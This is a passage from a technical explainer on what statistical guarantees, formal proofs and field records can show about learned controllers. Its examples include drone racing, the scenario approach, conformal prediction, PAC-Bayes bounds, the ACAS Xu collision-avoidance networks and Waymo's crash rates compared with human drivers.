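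Swift raced three human champions and won 15 of 25 races. It also recorded the fastest time, about half a second ahead of the best human. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

The 25 races, which total less than ten minutes of flying, show that the controller can fly at the level of a champion. No proof about a model could have shown this. However, the races do not establish how reliable the controller is. The 95% interval for its win rate is 41% to 77%, so it is uncertain whether it wins more than half of such races. The interval for hitting a gate is 6% to 35% of races. Both intervals treat the races as independent, although the same three pilots flew the same track repeatedly.

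Swift's controller is small, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, so its size is not the main obstacle to a proof. A proof would also have to cover the camera, the gate-detection software, the airflow around a drone at racing speed and the opponent. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift's perception could fail if the lighting changed. They also say they had not trained Swift to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots could continue if their drone still worked.

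## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Counting failures requires a finished controller and a fresh batch of runs. Several statistical methods let engineers use their data to choose something as well, such as an error limit, a design or the controller itself, and still guarantee how future runs will turn out. They need samples of the conditions of use, but no formula for their distribution. Most of these guarantees contain two probabilities:

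*With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the data, the result fails in at most a fraction ε of future runs.*

The risk ε concerns the conditions the machine will meet. β is the chance of drawing what *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) calls a "bad" set of samples, for example one recorded when no strong gusts happened to occur. Engineers usually choose a very small β, because a misleading data set affects every later run.

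### The scenario approach

Suppose an engineer chooses the limit W on pushes in the one-state example by recording 299 independent runs and setting W to the strongest push in any of them. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of future runs will contain a push above W. Each data point has to be a whole run, because a limit that covers 99% of single pushes would still be exceeded in most runs of 100 steps.

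The scenario approach extends this to designs with several adjustable numbers. The engineer draws N scenarios and finds the best design that meets the requirement in all of them. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that with d adjustable numbers, the probability that the design's true risk exceeds ε is at most

β = sum, for i from 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

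where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. This is also the probability that a controller with failure rate ε fails at most d − 1 times in N tests. The earlier table of test numbers therefore applies here too, and each further adjustable number costs as much data as one further failure. A design with three adjustable numbers, for example, needs 628 scenarios at 95% confidence and 1% risk.

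The theorem works because at most d of the scenarios determine the best design, and removing any of the others would not change it. The design has in effect passed a test on those others. For ten adjustable numbers, a risk of 1% and a β of 1 in 100,000, Campi and Garatti's formula requires 2,942 scenarios, while an earlier bound required 8,675. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) gives a simpler but more cautious rule:

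N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d − 1)

In the same case, it requires 4,103 scenarios. Reducing β to 1 in 10 billion raises the number only to 6,406, whereas reducing ε tenfold multiplies it by ten. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the result holds for any distribution of scenarios.

However, the scenarios must be independent draws from the conditions of use. The problem must also be convex, meaning any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and a network has thousands of adjustable numbers. Researchers can still apply the method to a few numbers after training. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses it to check reachable sets from a neural network.

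### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a limit on the next one. The engineer gives each of n runs a score, such as its largest sensor error, and sorts the scores. The next run's score will be no higher than the k-th smallest with probability at least 1 − α, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The only assumption is that the runs, including the next one, are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Independent runs under fixed conditions satisfy this assumption, but successive steps of one run do not, because each step depends on the one before.

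For example, suppose the one-state controller reads its position from a camera, and the engineer records the largest reading error in each of 99 runs. With α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest of these errors. If that is 0.4, the reading error stays within 0.4 throughout the next run with 95% probability. When it does, a state within 0.5 of the target moves to at most 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5 from it, so a run that starts in this range provably never leaves it. The limit holds only while the controller stays the same, since a different controller would move the system to other positions, where the camera would record other images.

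The 95% here combines the two probabilities because it averages over both the 99 recorded runs and the next one. For about 44% of possible sets of 99 runs, the limit covers less than 95% of future runs, and for about 2.5% it covers less than 90%. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 95% of future runs must use the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys how researchers use such limits to design and verify controllers and to monitor them in operation.

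### PAC-Bayes bounds

A controller usually does better on its training data than on new data. PAC-Bayes theory bounds this difference, so engineers can use the same data for training and for the guarantee. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P over controllers. Training replaces P with another distribution, Q. The robot draws its controller at random from Q, and the guarantee applies to this random choice.

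Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, state a general version of the bound. If each run simply succeeds or fails, it becomes

failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training environments. The failure rate is an average over new environments and over the controllers in Q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q away from P. If P gives M controllers equal weight and training selects one of them, KL is ln M. With δ = 0.05, the bound adds the following margins, in percentage points:

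| Choice made in training | KL | 1,000 environments | 10,000 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller out of 50 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| One controller out of a million | 13.8 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Larger change | 100 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Very large change | 1,000 | 71.1 | 22.5 |

Choosing from a million controllers instead of 50 loosens the bound only slightly. But fixing thousands of network weights precisely can make the KL divergence so large that the bound exceeds 100%, so training has to keep both terms of the bound small.

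Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, proved guarantees of this kind for robots that avoid obstacles using a depth sensor. With 1,000 training environments, they guaranteed that a ground robot would cross new obstacle fields without a collision at least 87.9% of the time on average. A neural network that grasps objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6% after training on 2,000 objects. For a small drone, the guarantee derived from simulated environments was 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The 95% confidence interval for that result is 68% to 99%, so the trials are consistent with the guarantee but too few to test it well.

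When there is plenty of data, a separate test is better. If the controller is fixed before being tested on 1,000 fresh environments, a standard bound of the same kind adds only 3.9 points.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing protects a controller against an attacker, or a fault, that alters its observations. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to every observation before the controller sees it. The attacker has a budget B for the whole run, which limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If runs succeed with probability p under the added noise alone, then under any attack within the budget

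probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker may watch the run and adapt to it, which earlier smoothing proofs did not allow for. Kumar and colleagues proved that even so, the worst case is no worse than spending the entire budget on the first observation. The problem then reduces to comparing two normal distributions whose centres are B apart.

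Suppose σ is 0.2 and the controller completes 299 noisy runs without a failure. With 95% confidence over these tests, p is at least 99%. A future run then succeeds with probability at least 90.8% under an attack with B = 0.2, and at least 62.8% under one with B = 0.4. These budgets are small for long runs, since 0.2 spread evenly over 100 steps allows a change of only 0.02 per step. A constant sensor error of 0.1 over the same run would need a budget of 1, for which the guaranteed minimum probability of success is below 1%.

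Here the designer generates the noise, so knows its distribution exactly, but the attack budget is still an assumption, and the guarantee requires the plant to behave as it did in the tests. On the cart-pole task and the video game Pong, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee a higher average score against every attack within the budget than unprotected controllers achieved under one practical attack. *CROP* (2021) bounds percentiles of the total reward as well as its average, which gives more information about bad runs.

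### Adding a margin for changed conditions

Suppose a scenario design has a risk of at most 1%, but 5% of the runs in service occur under conditions that could not appear in the data. If all of those runs fail, the total failure rate can reach almost 6%. Collecting more data from the old conditions would not help. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) notes that without a link between the old distribution and the new one, it is extremely hard to prove anything.

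Herceg and Antunes link the two distributions by assuming a maximum Wasserstein distance, ρ, between them. This distance is the average amount by which the outcomes of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It is 0.08 if every push becomes stronger by 0.08, or if one push in a hundred becomes stronger by 8. The extra term in their bound is ρ·L, where L limits how much the cost of a run can change per unit change in the disturbances.

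L depends on the controller. If the one-state plant has no actuator limit and the cost is the square root of the sum of squared states, L is at most 1.25 with u = −x, so a shift of ρ = 0.08 adds at most 0.1. With the weaker rule u = −0.3x, L can approach 10 in long runs, and the same shift can add almost 0.8. Training that minimises the bound will therefore favour controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances.

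Herceg and Antunes tested this in simulation on a linear plant with a position and a velocity, over ten steps, with δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.08. After they shifted the average disturbance, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every sample size tested, while the robust bound held. The robust controllers also had lower costs under the shift. But they chose a shift within the assumed distance, so the experiment shows how the method performs when that assumption is true and doesn't test whether it is realistic. The bound also concerns the average cost. If a crash is scored as 0 or 1, there is no finite L, because a tiny change in a disturbance can decide whether the system crashes.

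*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second controller to limit the shift. This controller is L1-DRAC, the adaptive method mentioned earlier, which runs beneath the learned policy and guarantees a limit on the Wasserstein distance. The approach requires assumptions about the plant but no samples of the shift.

### Measuring the gap between a model and a simulator

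Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate, for every state and command, how far a simple model's prediction can be from the average result of a detailed, random simulator. They then design a controller that treats this gap as a disturbance. For a small wheeled robot, they ran each sampled combination of state and command 1,000 times. In 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point, the new controller had no collisions, while an earlier one that ignored the simulator's randomness had 44.

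The group also reports guarantees of 95.95% for the robot and 93.8% for a pendulum. These are the probabilities, over random draws of the data, that the guarantee holds, and it covers only the average path. The average path can run safely down the middle of a corridor even if half the runs hit the left wall and half hit the right.

The published numbers do not support the robot's guarantee. The chance that an average over N runs is off by more than a margin m is at most

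variance / (m²·N)

With the listed variance bound of 0.007, a margin of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, this comes to 0.07, but the paper lists 0.0028. Using the listed settings throughout gives a guarantee of about 57%. The gap function also allows a position error of about 0.11 per step, although the robot can move only 0.01 in that time. No controller could be guaranteed to avoid obstacles under a disturbance that large. The 1,000 runs without a collision are still good test evidence for that starting point in that simulator.

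### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

A controller can also stop when its training no longer determines what it should do. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) train a policy on an expert's demonstrations, together with several "validators", other policies that also fit the demonstrations. The policy runs until a validator disagrees with it. The method selects the validators using recordings of the expert in the new environment, which need to show only the states, not the expert's actions.

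For deterministic policies, the theorem bounds how often the policy stops in the original environment and how much worse than the expert it does in the new one before it stops. It makes no assumption about the size of the shift between the two environments. However, with 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, limiting both quantities to 10% (the second as a share of the largest possible cost) takes about a million demonstrations and as many recordings. The experiments used 30 demonstrations and a simplified algorithm, so their results are empirical and the theorem does not guarantee them.

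In these tests, the expert took over whenever the policy stopped. When a pendulum became 40% heavier, this handover recovered 99.8% of the performance gap between the policy and the expert. With the original pendulum, the policy stopped in only 2.4% of runs. For a two-legged walker whose motors had dropped to 40% of their torque, the handover recovered 51% of the gap. After a single shove at the start, it recovered nothing, because the later states looked familiar. The theorem doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the new environment, and a large shift could make it stop in nearly every run. Stopping helps only if someone can take over or the machine can stop safely, which a drone in flight often cannot.

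### Testing a wider range before deployment

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, try to cover more conditions from the start. They begin with a region of starting states that a Lyapunov function certifies for a linear model. They train a network there, test it on random simulated runs, and add any failures to the training set. Once the network passes, they enlarge the region and repeat. Their final claim is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of runs fail. By the binomial formula, 459 runs without a failure are enough to support this claim.

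The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the initial ones for a cart-pole and 224 times as large for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. If these figures refer to volume, both regions grew by about 57% in width on average. The initial and final regions also have different kinds of guarantee, since the initial one has a proof for a simplified model and the final one may contain failures.

Repeated testing weakens the claim further. Each network with a failure rate above 1% has up to a 1% chance of passing. If 20 such networks are tested, the chance that at least one passes can reach 18%. Increasing the number of runs per test from 459 to 757 is enough to keep that chance below 1%.

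The group then tested the networks on real hardware, including in wind from a powerful fan. The network trained with added noise tracked its path best on the quadrotor, while the linear controller failed in the wind. These results are encouraging, but the 1% bound applies only to the simulated runs. This limit matters because both networks from the first stage had passed the same statistical test on the smaller region, yet neither could complete the quadrotor's course in a second, more detailed simulator.

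### Checking the size of the shift

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a method can cope with shifted data only if its assumption about the shift is testable, plausible or enforced by how people collect the data. Measurements can show that a shift exceeds the Wasserstein limit of 0.08, because the distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their averages. Showing that a shift stays within the limit is much harder. In Herceg and Antunes's example, each run has 22 disturbance values, and two batches of 1,000 runs from the same distribution would typically measure about 0.08 apart or more, because so few points lie close together in 22 dimensions. If the shift can affect only the average, 1,000 runs are plenty, but that restriction needs its own evidence.

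Rare conditions are hard to detect with any such check. An engineer needs 299 runs in service to have a 95% chance of seeing at least once a condition that affects 1% of runs. The same number of runs without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1% of runs fail, with no assumption about the shift. A distributional margin is therefore most useful before deployment, when those runs are not yet available, but its size is then largely a matter of judgement.

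Some shifts do not appear in the inputs. An icy road can look like a wet one to a camera, although the car responds differently to the same command on each. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports on this kind of change in a system that classifies requests. With 2,000 probes, monitoring detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time. Comparing predicted with actual motion, as in the earlier monitor example, can reveal such a change, but only with data from the real machine. Repeatedly measuring the gap between a model and a simulator does not measure the gap between the simulator and the road.

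## One collision-avoidance system examined by proof and by simulation

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when and which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. In the 2010s, researchers compressed the decision table of an early prototype into a set of neural networks. Other groups have since examined these networks by proof, exhaustive search and random simulation, so we can compare the results of these methods on the same controller.

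### From a table to 45 networks

The prototype issues advice once a second. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It can advise a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second, either left or right, or report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The designers scored each of these five options at every point on a grid of states, and the system picks the option with the best score.

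Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. A thinned version with 120 million states still needed over 2 GB, and they estimated that older certified aircraft computers had room for only about 120 MB. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage about 1,000-fold, to 2.4 MB. It took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so they replaced it with 45 smaller networks, only one of which is needed for any given state. Each covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation.

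Julian and colleagues compared the table and the networks by counting near mid-air collisions in simulation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) defines these as events in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In ten million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the first set of 45 networks did worse than the table, with 1,846 near mid-air collisions compared with 1,472. Julian and colleagues found that the networks could not reproduce a sharp jump in the table's scores and responded too little to adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. After they changed the training to deal with both problems, the networks' count fell to 1,451. That is 21 fewer than the table's count, a difference that may well be due to chance.

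### Properties of a single output

The networks soon became a standard test for verifiers, and VNN-COMP still uses a set of 45 networks. These have 50 neurons per layer instead of 45, so the simulation results do not apply to them directly. Ten properties published in 2017 specify what a network should output for all inputs in a given region. One requires that the network not report "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers proved this for 42 of the networks.

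The proof does not imply that the aircraft avoid each other. This property covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, too soon for even a strong turn to move an aircraft 30 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, a near mid-air collision follows even though the network gave the required advice. At longer distances, the outcome depends on a series of advisories, often from several of the networks, and a property of a single output does not cover that series.

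A violation can also be harmless. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. At least 35 networks violate it, but the researchers judged this acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice.

### Searching backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the closed loop and asked whether two aircraft that start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) can end up within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice immediately and exactly, both speeds stay constant and the intruder flies straight. Sensor errors or a slow pilot therefore cannot explain a collision under these conditions, but a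 proof of safety under them would not cover an intruder that manoeuvres.

To make the search finite, they rounded the state before passing it to the network, as Jia and Rinard had done for single outputs, but did not round the aircraft's motion. One run of the network then gives its output for every state in a grid cell. In the coarsest version, the network receives positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees.

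The search runs backwards because the collision states fill a much smaller region than the possible starting states. Bak and Tran divided this region into about 1.27 million small sets, which together cover all speeds, headings and previous advisories. For each set, the program does the following:

1. It calculates exactly where both aircraft were one second earlier, given the last advisory.
2. It runs the networks on every grid cell that overlaps these earlier positions, and keeps the cells where they would have given that advisory.
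3. It repeats both steps from the remaining cells, until none are left or one lies outside the system's range.

If every set becomes empty, the rounded system is safe. If a chain reaches a valid starting state, the rounded system has a collision course, and the researchers replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, the researchers repeat the search on a finer grid.

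The coarsest grid was enough for the search to find a collision course, usually in less than a minute. The original networks also failed on that course.

In one case, the system causes a near collision between an aircraft flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If the aircraft flew straight on, the intruder would pass about 4,260 feet away. Instead, when the intruder is still 54,540 feet away, the system advises a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, until the two are 254 feet apart.

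That intruder is flying at about 750 miles per hour, so such an encounter should be rare. Another case involves more ordinary speeds, about 76 miles per hour for the system's own aircraft and 266 for the intruder. The two aircraft start on a collision course, and the system has over two minutes to prevent the collision. Shortly before the end, it switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's direction crosses the line directly behind the system's own aircraft, so the input for that direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft's relative positions have hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the failure.

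### Random simulation of the same networks

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions, with starting angles and speeds drawn evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters in level flight and another 100 with changing altitude. On average, a batch contained 17 unsafe runs in level flight but only 0.07 with changing altitude, because the aircraft must also be at the same altitude when they meet. A single batch with changing altitude would have about a 93% chance of containing no unsafe runs.

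The table compares the speeds, in feet per second, in the most extreme failures that each method found.

| Failure | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, level flight | 927.6 | 390.1 |
| Fastest own aircraft, level flight | 452.3 | 881.6 |
| Fastest own aircraft, changing altitude | 343.0 | 964.1 |

The unsafe random runs in level flight typically combined a fast intruder, averaging 998 feet per second, with a slow own aircraft, averaging 133. The search shows that slower intruders can also be dangerous, which a tester might not realize from these runs alone. However, random runs are the simplest kind of testing, and a falsifier might have found more of these cases.

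The random runs also show how much the system reduces near collisions. The search can't show this, because it would return "unsafe" whether the system prevented 99% of them or none. Seen from 62,000 feet away, a circle with a radius of 500 feet spans 0.92 of the 360 degrees around an aircraft. If both aircraft always flew straight, about 0.26% of the random starts in level flight would therefore lead to a near collision, or about 3,850 per batch. With the networks giving advice, the average was 17. The simulations checked the distance only once a second and may have missed some fast passes, but the system reduced the number of near collisions by more than 99%.

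### Overall risk in realistic traffic

Some angles and speeds are more common than others in real encounters. Katz and colleagues describe how testers account for this by drawing encounters from statistical models of air traffic, some of them based on nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A proof can establish this ratio only if it includes how often each kind of encounter occurs.

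The risk ratio can also hide near collisions that the system causes. If a system prevents 100 near collisions and causes 5 new ones, the ratio is the same as if it had prevented 95 and caused none. Bak and Tran make this point about the aircraft that turned into the intruder's path. A simulation can count the new near collisions separately by running each encounter with and without the system, but only if its sample includes encounters where the system causes one.

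While developing ACAS Xa, the version for large manned aircraft, the team also flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check and improve its simulation tools.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the failures involved a slow own aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They halved the grid steps for position and speed. The program checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors and found no path to a collision. The proof failed for speeds of 950 to 1,000 feet per second, and a finer grid led to a real failure of the original networks at 964 feet per second. The aircraft came within 498.5 feet of each other at the same altitude, inside the 500-foot limit.

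The proof covers only the rounded system. The original networks receive exact values and may give different advice between the grid points. Engineers could remove this gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, a design that Bak and Tran suggest could be attractive for certification. The proof also checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so the proof does not strictly rule out a near collision between checks. The speed range also limits the proof's practical value, because 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise.

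The same method can prove safety at lower speeds if each aircraft's speed is fixed. With the own aircraft at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the proof for the rounded system took one minute. An earlier method needed 227 processor hours at these speeds, using smaller networks from a simplified version of the system. But the earlier method can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, which Bak and Tran's proof leaves out.

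### Work since 2022

None of these failures shows a fault in ACAS Xu as aircraft would use it. Researchers made the networks to compress a prototype of the system. Katz and colleagues describe the ACAS X family as using tables, and say that researchers have only explored neural compression.

In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak proposed closed-loop properties for the 45 networks, but researchers still use the older open-loop ones. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) estimates how often the networks violate the property about distant, slow intruders. It says the property forbids "clear of conflict" from being the best option, while the original forbids it only from being the worst. Either version can test a verifier, but the new one would make no sense as a safety requirement. For networks that give vertical advice, as VerticalCAS does, *Provably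 Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) aims for proofs that hold for unlimited time.

Neural networks may not be necessary at all. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) store the advice as a graph of yes-or-no questions about the state and merge identical parts. The graph gives exactly the same advice as the table at every grid point. Five tables of 944 MB each shrink to about 12 MB in total, well below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues aimed for.

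Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the benchmark networks with their tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of the states where no turn was needed, but on only 57% to 70% of those where the tables advised one. These tables differ in size from the one Julian and colleagues describe, so the networks may have been trained on a different version, which would explain part of the disagreement.

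Four of the ten properties from 2017 failed on at least one of the tables, but this is weak evidence that the tables are faulty too. Two of the four were each written for a single network and fail only on tables for other previous advisories. The other two concern scores, which the graphs do not store, so Boniol and colleagues cannot have checked them in their original form.

The missing scores also limit what the graphs can do, because ACAS Xu combines scores when it avoids several intruders at once or when its sensors leave the state uncertain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) instead keeps the networks and combines them with the table. According to Boniol and colleagues, such a combination needs at least 65 MB of storage per table. Even an exact copy of a table would need a closed-loop check, since it would reproduce any collision course that the table contains.

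## Records of systems in service

Driverless cars have produced the largest body of evidence on learned controllers in service. Their driving systems combine trained networks with conventional software, maps, sensors, brakes and remote staff. In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The crash record therefore covers the whole system and can't show how much of a good or bad result is due to the learned parts.

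### How many miles a claim needs

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars must travel to support claims about their safety at 95% confidence. The benchmark was the 2013 US record of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
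| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the same zero-failure formula as the hardware tests described earlier. The mileage in the last row would give a fleet whose death rate really is 20% lower an 80% chance of showing it. For a 5% improvement, the required mileage rises to 215 billion. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release.

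Fleets have grown since then. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years. Kalra also calculated that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks, and wrote in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that "widespread deployment will be the true test". Testing this way exposes the public to the risk while the evidence accumulates.

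Large improvements are easier to demonstrate. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, then after about 580 million miles it would have an 87% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same areas, road types and vehicle types.

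The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. As Waymo points out, comparing a robotaxi's rate with the number of crashes per mile would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as an equally safe human driver.

Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles had significantly lower rates than human drivers of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with airbag deployments (76% to 98%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

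By March 2026 the record covered more than 220 million miles, with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark. By June it covered 271.3 million miles, and the reduction was 95%. The table shows the June figures for the main types of injury crash.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
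| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Serious crashes are much rarer. The published percentages imply that Waymo had 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. If we treat the human figure as exact, 3 crashes are compatible with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but the benchmark there predicts only about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

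Waymo also states that "at least 841 people" avoided injury. That number is not a minimum, because it depends on an estimate that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. The estimate is reasonable, but without it the difference would be about 510 crashes, and the reduction in the injury-crash rate would be 74% instead of 82%.

### An independent count

For its own comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, started from 1,692 reports to NHTSA for 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and other unsuitable cases left 736 crashes across several companies. The researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo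 cars with no human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles by this count, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements are subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a "yes" biases the comparison against Waymo.

The study also helps explain the front-to-rear crashes in Waymo's figures. Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers. Other vehicles ran into Waymo cars from behind 40% less often, but this estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval includes zero difference.

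The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two crashes there. The low figure for San Francisco depends heavily on the benchmark. The next table shows this using human injury crashes per million miles, and its middle column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues |
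|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks agree closely in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's weighting matches its driving more closely but relies on a model of how risk varies across a city. Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower benchmark of 1.27.

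Another objection is that many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people could be hurt. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less common. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average does not make a system "safe". Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, accounted for the age of the cars in a study of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

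Critics also object that much of the evidence comes from Waymo. Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluation, and in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*, the physician Jonathan Slotkin asks for federal rules on reporting mileage and verifying data. Waymo replies that NHTSA can investigate missing crash reports and that anyone can download the list of cases and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study has no Waymo authors, but it also depends on Waymo's published mileage. However, Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage threefold to hide a crash rate equal to that of human drivers.

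The lack of mileage data is a bigger problem for other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published suitable mileage figures. Companies with poor results have less reason to publish their mileage, so the public record may favour companies with good results.

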